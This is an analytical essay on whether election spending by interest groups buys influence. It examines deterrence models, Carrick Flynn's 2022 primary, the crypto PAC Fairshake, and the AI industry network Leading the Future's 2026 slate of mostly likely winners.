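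The emails did not claim that the visitors had given to the member they wanted to meet, although some staff may have assumed it. Kalla and Broockman suggest that offices may have hoped for future donations or wanted to keep the money from going to an opponent. If those were the reasons, rather than gratitude, a group known for giving generously could get good meetings even with members it has never supported, and would have less reason to spend on safe candidates in particular.

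It is also unclear how far the result extends to super PACs. Alexander says safe members want money partly because politicians who last long enough to matter never quite believe that a safe seat is safe. Niskanen Center's *How the money chase governs our elections* offers a firmer reason. In it, a political scientist describes party leaders rewarding members who contribute more to the party's campaigns. But a member can't pass on to her party an advertisement that a super PAC has run for her, and she has little use for it herself in an easy race. The evidence on access is therefore strongest for direct donations, which the law caps, and weakest for independent advertising, which is most of what the AI networks buy.

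### Deterrence

A group can also influence politicians with money it never spends. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) tries to explain why industries seem to get so much from Congress for so little. Federal protection was worth over $1 billion to American sugar producers in 1998, yet the industry gave only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle.

In their model, two candidates compete, and one interest group wants a policy that voters mildly dislike. The group announces what it will give each candidate, depending on what both of them promise. Suppose it offers the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to him, so she supports the policy as strongly as she would for a simple gift of $12,000. If her opponent refuses to support the policy,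 the group can raise its gift to her from $2,000 to $10,000, so he gives $8,000 worth of support too. The group therefore gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000.

Chamon and Kaplan then work out when the group should spend any money. Each dollar it gives the favourite buys more support from her but leaves a dollar less to threaten her opponent with, so giving is worthwhile only if she is likely enough to win. If the group values the policy θ times as much as voters dislike it, her chance of winning must be above ½ + 1/(2θ), which is 60 percent when θ is 5. In closer races the group keeps its money and threatens both candidates.

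This gives interest groups a reason to fund likely winners that is unrelated to changing the result. It also fits how they gave in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Non-partisan committees, which gave to both parties, provided an average of $182,000 to each candidate who won more than 60 percent of the vote and $133,000 to each candidate in a closer race. Committees that favoured one party provided more in the closer races, averaging $161,000 per candidate compared with $112,000 for those who won more than 60 percent. In the very closest races, only about 5 percent of the non-partisan committees gave to both candidates, which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's claim that such groups usually back both sides when a race is tight.

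The model fits Leading the Future better than Public First, because it concerns a policy that voters dislike. If voters want AI rules, a politician loses no votes by supporting them, and the industry's threat may be the main thing holding her back. Chamon and Kaplan's model includes only one interest group, so it doesn't show what happens when a second group makes its own threats.

Chamon and Kaplan's model doesn't fully explain why a politician in a safe seat would give in to the threat of advertising against her. In the basic version, candidates care only about winning, so a favourite will compromise on policy to avoid even a tiny fall in her chances. Chamon and Kaplan say their results hold if candidates also have views about the policy. But advertising against someone who is 20 points ahead hardly affects her chances, so even a fairly mild conviction should outweigh the threat. A primary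 is more dangerous for her, but the model leaves primaries out.

Chamon and Kaplan also assume that politicians believe the threat, which in practice requires a group to have enough money in reserve. Eleven of the 17 sugar committees each had at least $10,000, the legal limit per candidate at the time, so together they could threaten every House winner with $110,000. Across the whole House, that is $48 million, about 40 times what the sugar committees actually gave House candidates. Super PACs have no such cap, and they can use the same reserve to threaten hundreds of members at once, as long as few of them defy the group.

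A group must also be willing to help the other side. Tobacco committees gave 49 percent of their money to Democrats in 1990. After Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against the industry, that share fell to 21 percent by 1998, while the committees' total giving almost quadrupled. Finally, the group needs a reason to carry out the threat. Punishing a politician who has already refused costs money and may not change her mind, but a visible defeat can influence other politicians who see it. Backing safe candidates can't produce such a defeat, because advertising for an incumbent like Gottheimer does no harm to anyone who opposed AI rules.

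Very few defeats may be needed to change how other politicians behave. Brookings' *Even the perceived threat of a primary alters behavior in Congress* notes that only four House members lost primaries in 2018, yet members constantly say they fear losing one. Wallner and Kamarck, in *Anticipating Trouble*, argue that incumbents often exaggerate the danger and change their behaviour in advance to avoid it. A group might therefore fight one or two hard races and spend the rest of its money on likely winners, though most of the deterrent effect would come from the hard races.

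A near miss may also change how politicians vote. Grossback and colleagues found that members were more likely to change how they voted if their own margins had shrunk, but not if their margins had grown. The effect was small, about 5 percentage points, and the study did not cover attacks by interest groups. Still, it suggests that cutting an opponent's lead may influence votes more than adding to an ally's.

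A cheaper option is to attack a critic who is already losing and take credit for the defeat, as Smith says the crypto industry did in 2024. The result is at least as predictable as when a group backs a favourite. But the tactic works only if other politicians connect the loser with the issue and don't realise that she would have lost anyway.

### Reassurance

Politicians who privately favour AI rules may keep quiet because they fear the industry's money. Before Public First existed, Eth predicted that the AI industry would dominate politics on its issue much as crypto had, unless something changed. He thought Public First was such a change, partly because politicians had not expected a well-funded group in favour of AI rules. They had always known that AI companies could spend heavily on elections, so they had already allowed for something like Leading the Future. If Public First spent $50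 million against the industry's $100 million, Eth expected politicians to be more impressed by how much the advocates of AI rules had raised than by the gap.

Eth also expected voters to matter more if there was money on both sides of the regulation debate. It is hard for a politician to choose between voters who want regulation and donors who oppose it. If some donors support regulation too, she can side with the voters, which Eth thought most politicians would prefer to do anyway. A public fight between two large super PACs would also draw attention to AI, making it riskier for politicians to ignore what voters want.

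Like Grossback and colleagues, Eth relies on the principle that politicians react to what they did not expect. But he was making a forecast, with no evidence yet of how politicians had responded. The surprise also came mainly from the announcement, before Public First had supported many candidates, and it will wear off. By 2028, politicians will expect both networks to spend, so they will learn much less from another $50 million.

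Supporting safe candidates can still show that the network has money to spend and helps people who take its side. This works even if the advertisements never mention AI, because politicians and their staff can find out who paid for them. But a congresswoman deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill wants to know whether the network will defend her if the industry attacks, and advertising for a candidate nobody is attacking doesn't show that it will.

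A better choice would be a member whom the industry is attacking but who will probably survive. Her colleagues might have expected her to win, but they could not have been sure that the network would defend her. This option depends on the industry choosing to attack her. Defending a member in serious danger would be more convincing if she survived, but if she lost, her colleagues might decide that the network's protection was not worth much.

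## Two precedents: Carrick Flynn in 2022 and the crypto industry in 2024

When AI safety groups began planning for the 2026 elections, they had two recent precedents. In 2022, donors from their own circles spent a record sum on Carrick Flynn, a newcomer in Oregon, who lost badly. In 2024, the crypto industry spent roughly ten times as much across the country, and Congress soon passed a law the industry wanted. Neither case clearly shows whether the method behind it works.

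### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Carrick Flynn, an Oregonian with a law degree from Yale, had been a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He was well known in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon's new 6th District, with pandemic prevention as his first priority. The White House had published a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, and Congress had funded almost none of it. Flynn's supporters thought this was partly because no member treated the plan as a leading priority. Some argued that even a less than 1 percent chance that he would get it passed justified the effort.

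Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruist causes, paid for most of the advertising. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million on the race, including nearly $940,000 attacking Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. According to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022), no single PAC had ever spent more for a candidate in a House primary. Protect Our Future also funded $846,000 of spending by Justice Unites Us, a super PAC whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, though Flynn is white. Voters could not learn the source of that money until after the primary. Many effective altruists also gave Flynn's campaign the legal maximum of $2,900.

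Salinas won with about twice as many votes as Flynn. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the spending for Flynn at $14 million, or more than $1,200 for each vote he received. Even if the money won all of those votes, each cost four times what Neyman later assumed for Manhattan and twelve times his figure for an ordinary primary. This is an average, and the first million dollars may have won votes far more cheaply than the last. Still, a donor who divides a very large budget by a low price per vote will expect far too many votes.

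The seat wasn't safe either. Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)* shows that two forecasters rated the general election a toss-up and a third rated it as leaning Democratic. Raising Flynn's chance of winning the nomination by 10 percentage points would therefore have raised his chance of reaching Congress by only about 5. In Bores's Manhattan district, the same increase would have raised Bores's chance of reaching Congress by nearly 10.

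Local explanations for the defeat focused on Flynn himself. Willamette Week reported that he never campaigned in any traditional way, did not try to meet the mayor of the district's largest city, and alienated environmentalists. The outside money may have hurt him too. Three weeks before the primary, OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district* (2022) reported that no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending, and that nearly everyone was wondering why. One election can't show how much of the loss was due to a weak candidate and how much to suspicion of his backer.

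The campaign also annoyed people whose help the donors might later want. In an open letter, *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6*, a Salinas supporter complained that Democrats had donated heavily to answer "a tsunami of ads", some of them untrue, and that Salinas now faced a wealthy Republican in a very tight race. Salinas won the seat, so the donors had spent millions trying to defeat someone who was now a member of Congress.

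### Electing allies or influencing politicians already in office

Some effective altruists thought the mistake was trying to elect one of their own at all. They pointed out that a new member of the House has little power. Of the 101 new members in one recent Congress, only 14 were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87 percent chance of winning the House that November, and they won it, so Flynn would have started in the minority. The most likely obstacle to the pandemic plan was the Senate, where he would have had no vote.

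These critics also worried that running candidates would harm the movement. Effective altruism had no organised opponents in politics, but anyone running against its candidates would have a reason to attack it. Only about 3 percent of effective altruists were right-wing, so a movement that ran candidates would in practice become a faction of the Democratic Party, and Republicans would stop listening to it. The critics recommended using the movement's money and research to influence politicians already in office.

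Flynn's supporters had expected him to do some of his work in markups, the committee sessions where members amend bills, which a count of sponsors doesn't measure. A member can also serve for decades, so two years in the minority might not matter much. And if the pandemic plan failed because nobody in Congress would fight for it, meeting with members who mildly agreed might not have helped.

The worry about creating opponents was reasonable in 2022, when few people objected to preventing pandemics. It applies less to AI now, because Leading the Future opposes strict AI rules whether or not supporters of those rules run candidates. The critics also didn't object to helping campaigns in general, so their argument counts more against backing unknown insiders like Flynn than against backing established politicians in close races.

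FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that people connected to FTX had been leading the movement's political work, so the collapse destroyed that work and "poisoned the well for future efforts".

### How Fairshake spent its money in 2024

The collapse of FTX also pushed the rest of the crypto industry into elections. Federal regulators responded to the collapse with 98 cases and more than $6 billion in penalties, according to a study cited in Reuters' *Crypto blitzes midterms with $176 million to support allies* (2026). Kristin Smith, an industry lobbyist, told Reuters that "the only way out was to show political force". In 2023 the industry launched Fairshake. It raised about $260 million for the 2024 elections, three times as much as AIPAC, the pro-Israel group that had been the most feared single-issue spender.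 Most of the money came from two crypto companies, Coinbase and Ripple, and from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, made about $133 million in independent expenditures. By the figures in Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*, four Senate contests took more than half of that:

- about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio;
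- about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's primary;
- about $10 million each for two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, both in battleground states.

The other $63 million or so went to dozens of races, including easy ones for allies in both parties, such as Gottheimer and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican. But some of it went to close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington, where Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that Fairshake played a pivotal role and spent earlier and far more than AIPAC. So likely winners received less than half of the money, although most of the candidates Fairshake backed were likely winners.

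Fairshake's record looked extraordinary. BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto’s $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024) appeared three days after the election, when some of the closest races had not been called. Fairshake later claimed a 91 percent win rate. Nobody has published a full list of its candidates' odds before it spent anything, but *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives odds for 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Of these, 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning and another five had at least 75 percent.

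If the 27 favourites averaged 97 percent, the next five 82 percent and the remaining seven 50 percent, the expected number of wins is 27 × 0.97 + 5 × 0.82 + 7 × 0.50, or about 34 out of 39, which is 87 percent. If Fairshake's slate had similar odds, its 91 percent win rate amounts to about two more wins in every 50 races than expected, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison is rough, because the two lists differ and the forecasts already reflected some of the advertising. But a slate like this should win about 90 percent of its races without any help.

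### Would Porter and Brown have lost anyway?

Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, gave up her House seat to run for the Senate in 2024. She was an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known critic of crypto. Fairshake's advertisements attacked Porter on whatever focus groups found most damaging, mainly an accusation that she mistreated her staff. They did not mention crypto, which Alexander says almost no voters care about. She came a distant third in the primary, and only the top two advanced.

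Porter would very probably have lost without the attack ads. At $200 a vote, $10 million moves 50,000 votes, and several million people voted. Even five times as many votes would not have closed the gap. She also had to contend with ads from Adam Schiff, the leading Democrat, that raised the profile of a Republican he preferred to face in November.

Brown's defeat is harder to judge. He had represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years, chaired its banking committee, and wanted strict rules for crypto. Moreno, a car dealer who had founded a blockchain company, started with almost no name recognition, so advertising could do more for him than for a familiar candidate. He won by about 210,000 votes. Sides and colleagues estimated a cost of $200 a vote in Senate races. At that rate, $40 million would yield about 200,000 votes, almost the whole margin.

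That price is probably much too low for this race. NBC Los Angeles' *Bitcoiners celebrate as $40 million campaign brings down Ohio Sen. Sherrod Brown* reports that the contest drew more advertising than any previous Senate race, and Sides and colleagues found diminishing returns at very high levels of advertising. The same money buys only 16,000 votes at $2,500 each, the higher price used earlier for a toss-up. Ohio had also become a Republican state, and Donald Trump was at the top of the ballot. Fairshake may have widened Brown's defeat, but it probably did not decide who won.

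Politicians reacted to a simpler story, that Fairshake's money had defeated Brown and Porter, and believing it was enough to deter them. White recalls Fairshake announcing that Brown was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". An unnamed operative quoted in Alexander's post called Porter "a perfect choice" of target, because destroying someone for even slight criticism would frighten everybody else.

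Brown provides some of the best evidence that they did. When he ran again, he told the Associated Press that crypto was "a part of America's economy" and that he hoped it would expand opportunity (*Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*, 2025). Two years earlier, when reporters asked about the industry's threats, he had told them to "bring 'em on". His tone had changed more than his position, since he still promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd".

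### Why Congress became friendlier to crypto

The industry won several votes in Congress. In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, the House passed a bill the industry favoured, with support from both parties. In July 2025 Congress enacted the Genius Act, the first federal rules for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies usually tied to the dollar. The House also passed the Clarity Act, which would put most crypto oversight under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the industry's preferred regulator. According to Reuters, Stand With Crypto now gives an "A" to 332 members of Congress, up from 96 in 2023, though this is an industry group's own rating.

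At a crypto conference in August 2025, Tim Scott, the Republican who took over Brown's committee, thanked the audience for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown" and credited the industry with putting Moreno in the Senate. But Republicans held 53 Senate seats after the 2024 election, so they would have controlled the chamber, and Scott would have chaired the committee, even if Brown had kept his seat.

The change of president probably mattered more. Trump declared an end to the "war on crypto", and when a group of Republicans stalled the Genius Act, he made the deal that won their support. Reuters found that his family made about $2.3 billion from crypto ventures between mid-2024 and April 2026. The crypto super PACs can't take credit for his victory, since none of them gave money to a presidential candidate, according to Deccan Herald's *The crypto industry spent more than $130 million on the election*.

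Lobbying shaped the details of the Genius Act. *Issue 111* (White, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of Bo Hines, Trump's crypto adviser, who helped negotiate the law. Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, paid at least $6.3 million to a consulting firm that Hines co-owned with his father, and the payments began while he worked at the White House. Hines pressed legislators to double the time exchanges had to stop offering stablecoins that broke the new rules, a change that mainly helped Tether. After the law passed, Tether hired him to run its American business. An industry with such access may be able to get favourable clauses without a super PAC.

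Politicians could satisfy the crypto industry and lose hardly any votes. In a Pew poll, 55 percent of American adults called crypto a "very risky" investment, but people can dislike an investment without choosing a senator over it. That makes crypto an easier case than AI, where many voters want stricter rules.

Fairshake most plausibly influenced Democrats. Many of them voted for the Genius Act, though they had no president of their own party urging them to, as Republicans did. Some may have feared that Fairshake would spend against them as it had against Porter and Brown. Others may have been grateful for Fairshake's help, or sincerely believed that stablecoins needed rules. No study has separated these motives by comparing how similar members voted with and without the industry's money.

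Whatever influence the money had was limited. In September 2026 Senate Democrats blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's main goal, because they wanted ethics rules that would force Trump's family to sell its crypto holdings. Fairshake still had one of the largest reserves in American politics and had not yet lost to Brown. The threat of its spending may have been enough to sway Democrats when the issue seemed minor, but it did not outweigh a dispute that mattered to the whole party.

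### Fairshake in 2026

Fairshake then switched to backing only Republicans for the Senate. In the House it announced support for 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats. White reports in *Issue 111* that all 32 were incumbents and all but four held safe seats, while several reliable allies in hard races got nothing. According to White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, crypto super PACs spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, and their median spending per seat fell from $817,000 in 2024 to $367,000.

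Yet most of the money went to competitive contests or underdogs. In White's breakdown of the roughly $170 million that all crypto super PACs spent in 2026, these account for $132 million, and favourites in safe or likely seats account for about $39 million. A count of races obscures Fairshake's spending on a few expensive contests and makes its strategy look like backing sure winners. A group that backed only favourites in safe or likely seats would be copying less than a quarter of the spending.

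The industry did best in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of its $48.5 million backed winners. In a Maryland House primary, it spent $5.3 million on Adrian Boafo, who had raised $1.9 million and beat 23 other candidates, but other groups spent even more on him. In Alabama's Republican Senate primary, Barry Moore overtook the front-runner after a crypto super PAC spent $5 million on him, but Mother Jones' *How crypto billionaires are trying to buy a Senate seat in Alabama* (2026) notes that Trump had endorsed him a few weeks earlier. These wins help the industry's reputation, but they are weak evidence of how its spending affected the results.

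Two Illinois candidates won their primaries in spite of Fairshake's attacks. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic Senate primary with the support of the governor, JB Pritzker. DL News reports that Pritzker gave at least $5 million to a super PAC backing her. In a Chicago-area House primary, La Shawn Ford beat a dozen opponents after raising only $500,000, despite $2.5 million of advertising against him. His win is especially hard to reconcile with the theory that Fairshake can end careers, because he had neither a backer as powerful as Stratton's nor much money to respond with.

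Brown's second race was the largest test. The vote shares below come from CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026), with a small part of the 2026 vote still uncounted.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's opponent | Bernie Moreno | Jon Husted |
| Crypto spending against Brown | about $40 million | about $64 million |
| Brown's share | 46.4% | 49.7% |
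| Opponent's share | 50.2% | 45.5% |

The margin moved 8 points towards Brown although the industry spent 60 percent more. The advertising may still have had some effect, since Brown had a different opponent, Trump was not on the ballot, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. But the result shows that national conditions could easily outweigh the advertising, which makes it harder to believe that crypto money unseated Brown in 2024.

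Fairshake also lost two of the other three competitive general elections it entered, including one where it backed Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Fairshake won in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging the Republican senator Pete Ricketts. About half of the $154.5 million that White counts for Fairshake backed candidates who lost.

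Democrats took both chambers, and Warren became the favourite to chair the Senate Banking Committee. The Block's *The Digital Chamber calls Sherrod Brown's win 'most consequential unfavorable result'* (2026) quotes an industry group's advice that crypto companies could no longer neglect moderate Democrats. Fairshake had helped some of those Democrats in the House, but it had just spent tens of millions of dollars trying to stop their party from winning the Senate.

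## Leading the Future's slate of likely winners in 2026

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's split into Democratic and Republican arms, shared a strategist with it, and backed many likely winners. Its 2026 slate is the largest trial so far of the safe-candidate approach on AI, though the group wanted lighter rules. Advocates of stricter rules can still learn from it, because a record of wins should impress other politicians in much the same way whoever funds it.

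### How the network chose its races

The network's first three candidates in Republican House primaries were Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. It spent at least $500,000 on each, and all three won on March 3. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) noted that the seats were Republican, "all but guaranteeing three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers". Steinmann already had Donald Trump's endorsement. Gober, a Trump ally, had a harder primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that called him a "MAGA warrior" and whose closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

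In May the network promised $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. The seats were open, but each race already had an obvious favourite. Trump had endorsed all three candidates, according to Fox News. Julia Letlow was the front-runner in Louisiana for both the nomination and the general election, and Kevin Hern led in Oklahoma. In Montana, the retiring senator had withdrawn minutes before the filing deadline and endorsed Kurt Alme, the network's choice.

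Leading the Future also supported incumbents in both parties, including some who had less in common with it. It called Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, a proven champion on AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had also endorsed three Democratic incumbents, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, and that all three had said AI needs regulation. The network evidently didn't require agreement on policy, which makes more sense if it wanted future winners to listen to it than if it wanted to change who won.

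A few of its choices were gambles. In Illinois it backed two former members of Congress seeking to return, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. Bean won her primary after the network spent $1.1 million, but Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* notes that crypto and pro-Israel groups also helped her. Jackson, who had been out of Congress for nearly 14 years, lost even though the network spent $1.4 million supporting him, the most it spent on any Democrat it favoured. Its largest gamble was its campaign against Alex Bores in New York.

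According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the network concentrated on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known to voters and to shape the candidates' approach to AI policy. Zac Moffatt, one of its two strategists, told Fox News that it wanted "a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress". The first reason fits the research on advertising, since primary voters can't rely on party labels. But a favourite gains little from becoming better known, so only the second reason applies, and the network offered no evidence that early help changes what a candidate later thinks about AI.

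For the general election, Leading the Future chose even safer races, announcing support for four Democrats running for the House and four Republicans running for the Senate. The Cook Political Report, a forecaster, rated none of the eight races competitive, according to a MarketWatch report carried by Newmoney.gr. Some of this spending had started much earlier. By July 2, American Mission, the network's Republican arm, was paying $252,901 for advertising and text messages for Hern's general election in Oklahoma (Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*).

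### Where the money went

Molly White's tracker, built from federal filings, shows that the network spent $37.3 million for or against 50 candidates (Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*). Two of those candidates account for more than a third of the total.

| Spending | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Against Alex Bores | $8.2 million | 22% |
| For Darline Graham, Senate candidate in South Carolina | $5.2 million | 14% |
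| On the other 48 candidates | $23.9 million, or about $500,000 each | 64% |

As with Fairshake, the number of races is a poor guide to where the money went. Most of the slate were likely winners who got about half a million dollars each, while the largest sums went to contests the network could lose. Graham, Jackson and Buckhout, who all lost, received about $7.1 million between them, roughly a quarter of what the network spent supporting candidates.

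Bloomberg gives a higher total, $54 million or more, in the story that NDTV Profit carried. White's tracker covers only federal independent expenditures. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network also sent $3 million to a committee for state elections in Florida. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* reported that the network's non-profit, Build American AI, confirmed spending over $5 million on advertisements about data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. If Bloomberg counted both amounts, they account for about half of the difference. On either total, the network spent far less than the $125 million it had planned at the start of the year.

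### Actual and expected wins

Bloomberg counted 41 wins among the network's 48 candidates, with two races still uncalled, so the final total would be 41 to 43 wins, or 85 to 90 percent.

No published list gives odds for the whole slate, so the division below is a guess at how many would have won without the network's help. It is based on the candidates whose position is known, most of whom were incumbents or endorsed front-runners in seats their party normally holds.

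| Type of candidate | Number | Assumed chance of winning the seat | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite in a safe seat | 36 | 95% | 34.2 |
| Leader in an open primary with a serious opponent | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| Candidate in an even contest | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Whole slate | 48 | | 41.8 |

Under these assumptions, the network's candidates won about as many seats as they would have won without its spending. Other reasonable assumptions give similar results. If six of the favourites were in even contests, the expected number of wins falls to about 39. If the favourites each had a 98 percent chance, it rises to about 43. Luck alone would typically move the result by two wins in either direction, even if the races were independent. They were not independent, because a national swing towards one party affects them all.

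The record doesn't show that the money was useless either, because most of the slate were favourites and few candidates needed the help. Even if the spending had raised the chances of all 12 doubtful candidates by 15 percentage points each, a large effect, it would have added only 1.8 wins on average, which is less than the ordinary variation from luck.

Individual margins are sometimes more informative. In a Montana House primary, Aaron Flint, who had Trump's endorsement, beat Al Olszewski by 30 points after the network spent $877,000 on advertising. Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with such money (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). At Neyman's price of $100 a vote for an ordinary primary, $877,000 buys about 8,800 votes. That would explain a 30-point margin only if fewer than 30,000 people had voted, and turnout in such a primary is usually far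 higher. Flint would probably have won without the network, and he lost in November.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The network spent more on Darline Graham's Senate race than on any other attempt to elect a candidate. American Mission had first spent $374,286 supporting her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, a long-serving Republican, before he died on July 11. Darline filled the seat on an interim basis, and Trump endorsed her before she had officially entered the race for the nomination. PBS reported that her political positions were unknown and that it was uncertain whether Trump's support would be enough. She beat Congressman Ralph Norman in a runoff in August.

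The seat looked safe, since Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. In October, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans put $5 million into the race. A person familiar with the plans told the Associated Press that this was more of an "insurance policy" and that Republicans were still confident (Associated Press' *Republicans to spend $5 million in South Carolina Senate race* (2026)). She lost to Annie Andrews, a pediatrician.

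News reports put the AI industry's spending on her at between about $2 million and $4.8 million. The figures differ because the reports have different dates and the money came through two committees. By early October, American Mission had spent only $1.19 million on her, including the money for the runoff (Citation Needed). In mid-October a new committee, Building the Future, began to advertise. The network's backers had set it up to support candidates who favoured data centers, the large computing facilities that AI depends on. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which also uses federal filings, shows that it spent $2.51 million, all of it on Graham. White's total for both committees in late November was $5.2 million, which leaves about $2.7 million for American Mission. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes $4.8 million to Building the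 Future and two campaign arms, but about half of that came from American Mission.

About $4 million of the $5.2 million therefore arrived after early October, when Republican strategists were already worried enough to spend on the race as a precaution. Some of the earlier money had gone into a contested runoff. Graham was running in a safe seat, but the network spent little on her while she was a safe candidate. Most of the money was meant to rescue a favourite in trouble, which is closer to the close-race approach.

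That attempt was defensible at the time. If Graham still had an 85 percent chance of winning, her race would get about half as much money as an even one under Snyder's rule. But the support gave her opponents something to attack. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, drawing on a Newsweek report, quotes her saying in an August debate that "We need to build data centers". It also describes a Democratic group's advertisement claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that Andrews called her "Data Center Darline".

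The two AI committees spent well over twice the $1.9 million that Graham's campaign reported raising to the Federal Election Commission (FEC's *GRAHAM, DARLINE*), so the accusation was easy to make. It may not have cost her the seat, though. Graham was a newcomer who had held office for less than four months, and Democrats also won statewide races in Texas, where Trump had been strong, so Andrews might have won without mentioning data centers.

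### Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina

The network spent much less on Buckhout, who also lost. American Mission put $509,067 into her March primary (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*). North Carolina had just redrawn her district to make it more favourable to Trump, so the network could reasonably expect that whichever Republican was nominated would probably win the seat. It had in effect chosen between Republicans and relied on the new district lines for the general election. By November, national opinion had moved towards the Democrats, and the redrawn district was not favourable enough for her to win.

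Her case shows why a spender should judge a seat's safety by how its candidate would do in a bad year. Republican seats that looked safe in March all depended on the same national mood. Besides Graham and Buckhout, the network backed Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi, whose race was still too close to call days after the election, although Republicans normally win the state easily. Backing candidates of both parties gives some protection, because a swing against one party helps the other party's candidates.

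If 36 favourites each have a 95 percent chance of winning, about two of them should lose, so two upsets do not prove that the network chose badly. But a favourite's loss draws more attention than a win. Few people outside Oklahoma had a reason to notice if Hern won, while Graham's defeat led the coverage of AI money after the election.

### The general election and the unspent reserve

Sledge's 5 percent figure for contested general elections, published in The Intercept on October 29, is a share of the two AI networks' direct spending over the whole year. HR NEWS (2026) gives his figures for the general election alone. By October 26, Public First had spent $1.1 million and Leading the Future $7.4 million. About 31 percent of that $7.4 million, or $2.3 million, had gone to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated competitive, mainly Graham's.

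The other $5.1 million went to races rated uncompetitive. This is the clearest example of safe-candidate spending in the network's record, because these candidates had already won their nominations and were unlikely to lose in November, but it is a small part of the budget. Most of the network's primary money also went to front-runners, but front-runners can lose primaries, and Bean's and Jackson's could easily have gone either way.

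The network still had $34 million in hand. Sledge thinks it held back after seeing how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence in politics, told MarketWatch that candidates "don't want" its support. Keeping a large reserve would also make sense under the deterrence theory, so outsiders can't tell whether the network is saving its money as a threat or has nowhere to spend it.

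The network's other choices fit a retreat better. It had planned to spend three times as much, and its non-profit spent at least $2.5 million in Ohio, which had a very close Senate race, without endorsing either candidate. The advertisements there praised the jobs that data centers create. If the network had been confident that it could reward and punish politicians, it would have had less need to improve the industry's image first. It might have been cautious because its support could put voters off. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, about three quarters said that support from AI super PACs would make them less likely to back a candidate (Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026)). The real effect must be much smaller, because most voters never learn who paid for an advertisement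 unless an opponent tells them.

Hauser gave no examples of candidates who had turned the network away. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to reject money from AI billionaires. But candidates cannot stop independent spending; they can only disown it. Micah Lasher, who gained from the network's attacks on Bores without being its candidate, disowned it on the night he won, telling both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

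### Whether the record impressed anybody

Early in the year, the network's win rate seemed to serve as publicity. After the March primaries, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it was proud to have backed three successful candidates who would be "champions for innovation in Congress". In April, Moffatt told Fox News that "our recent success" had allowed the network to expand into more primaries. Reporters often repeated the wins without asking whether the candidates would have won anyway. Even in October, the New York Times wrote that candidates backed by the two AI networks "almost always won".

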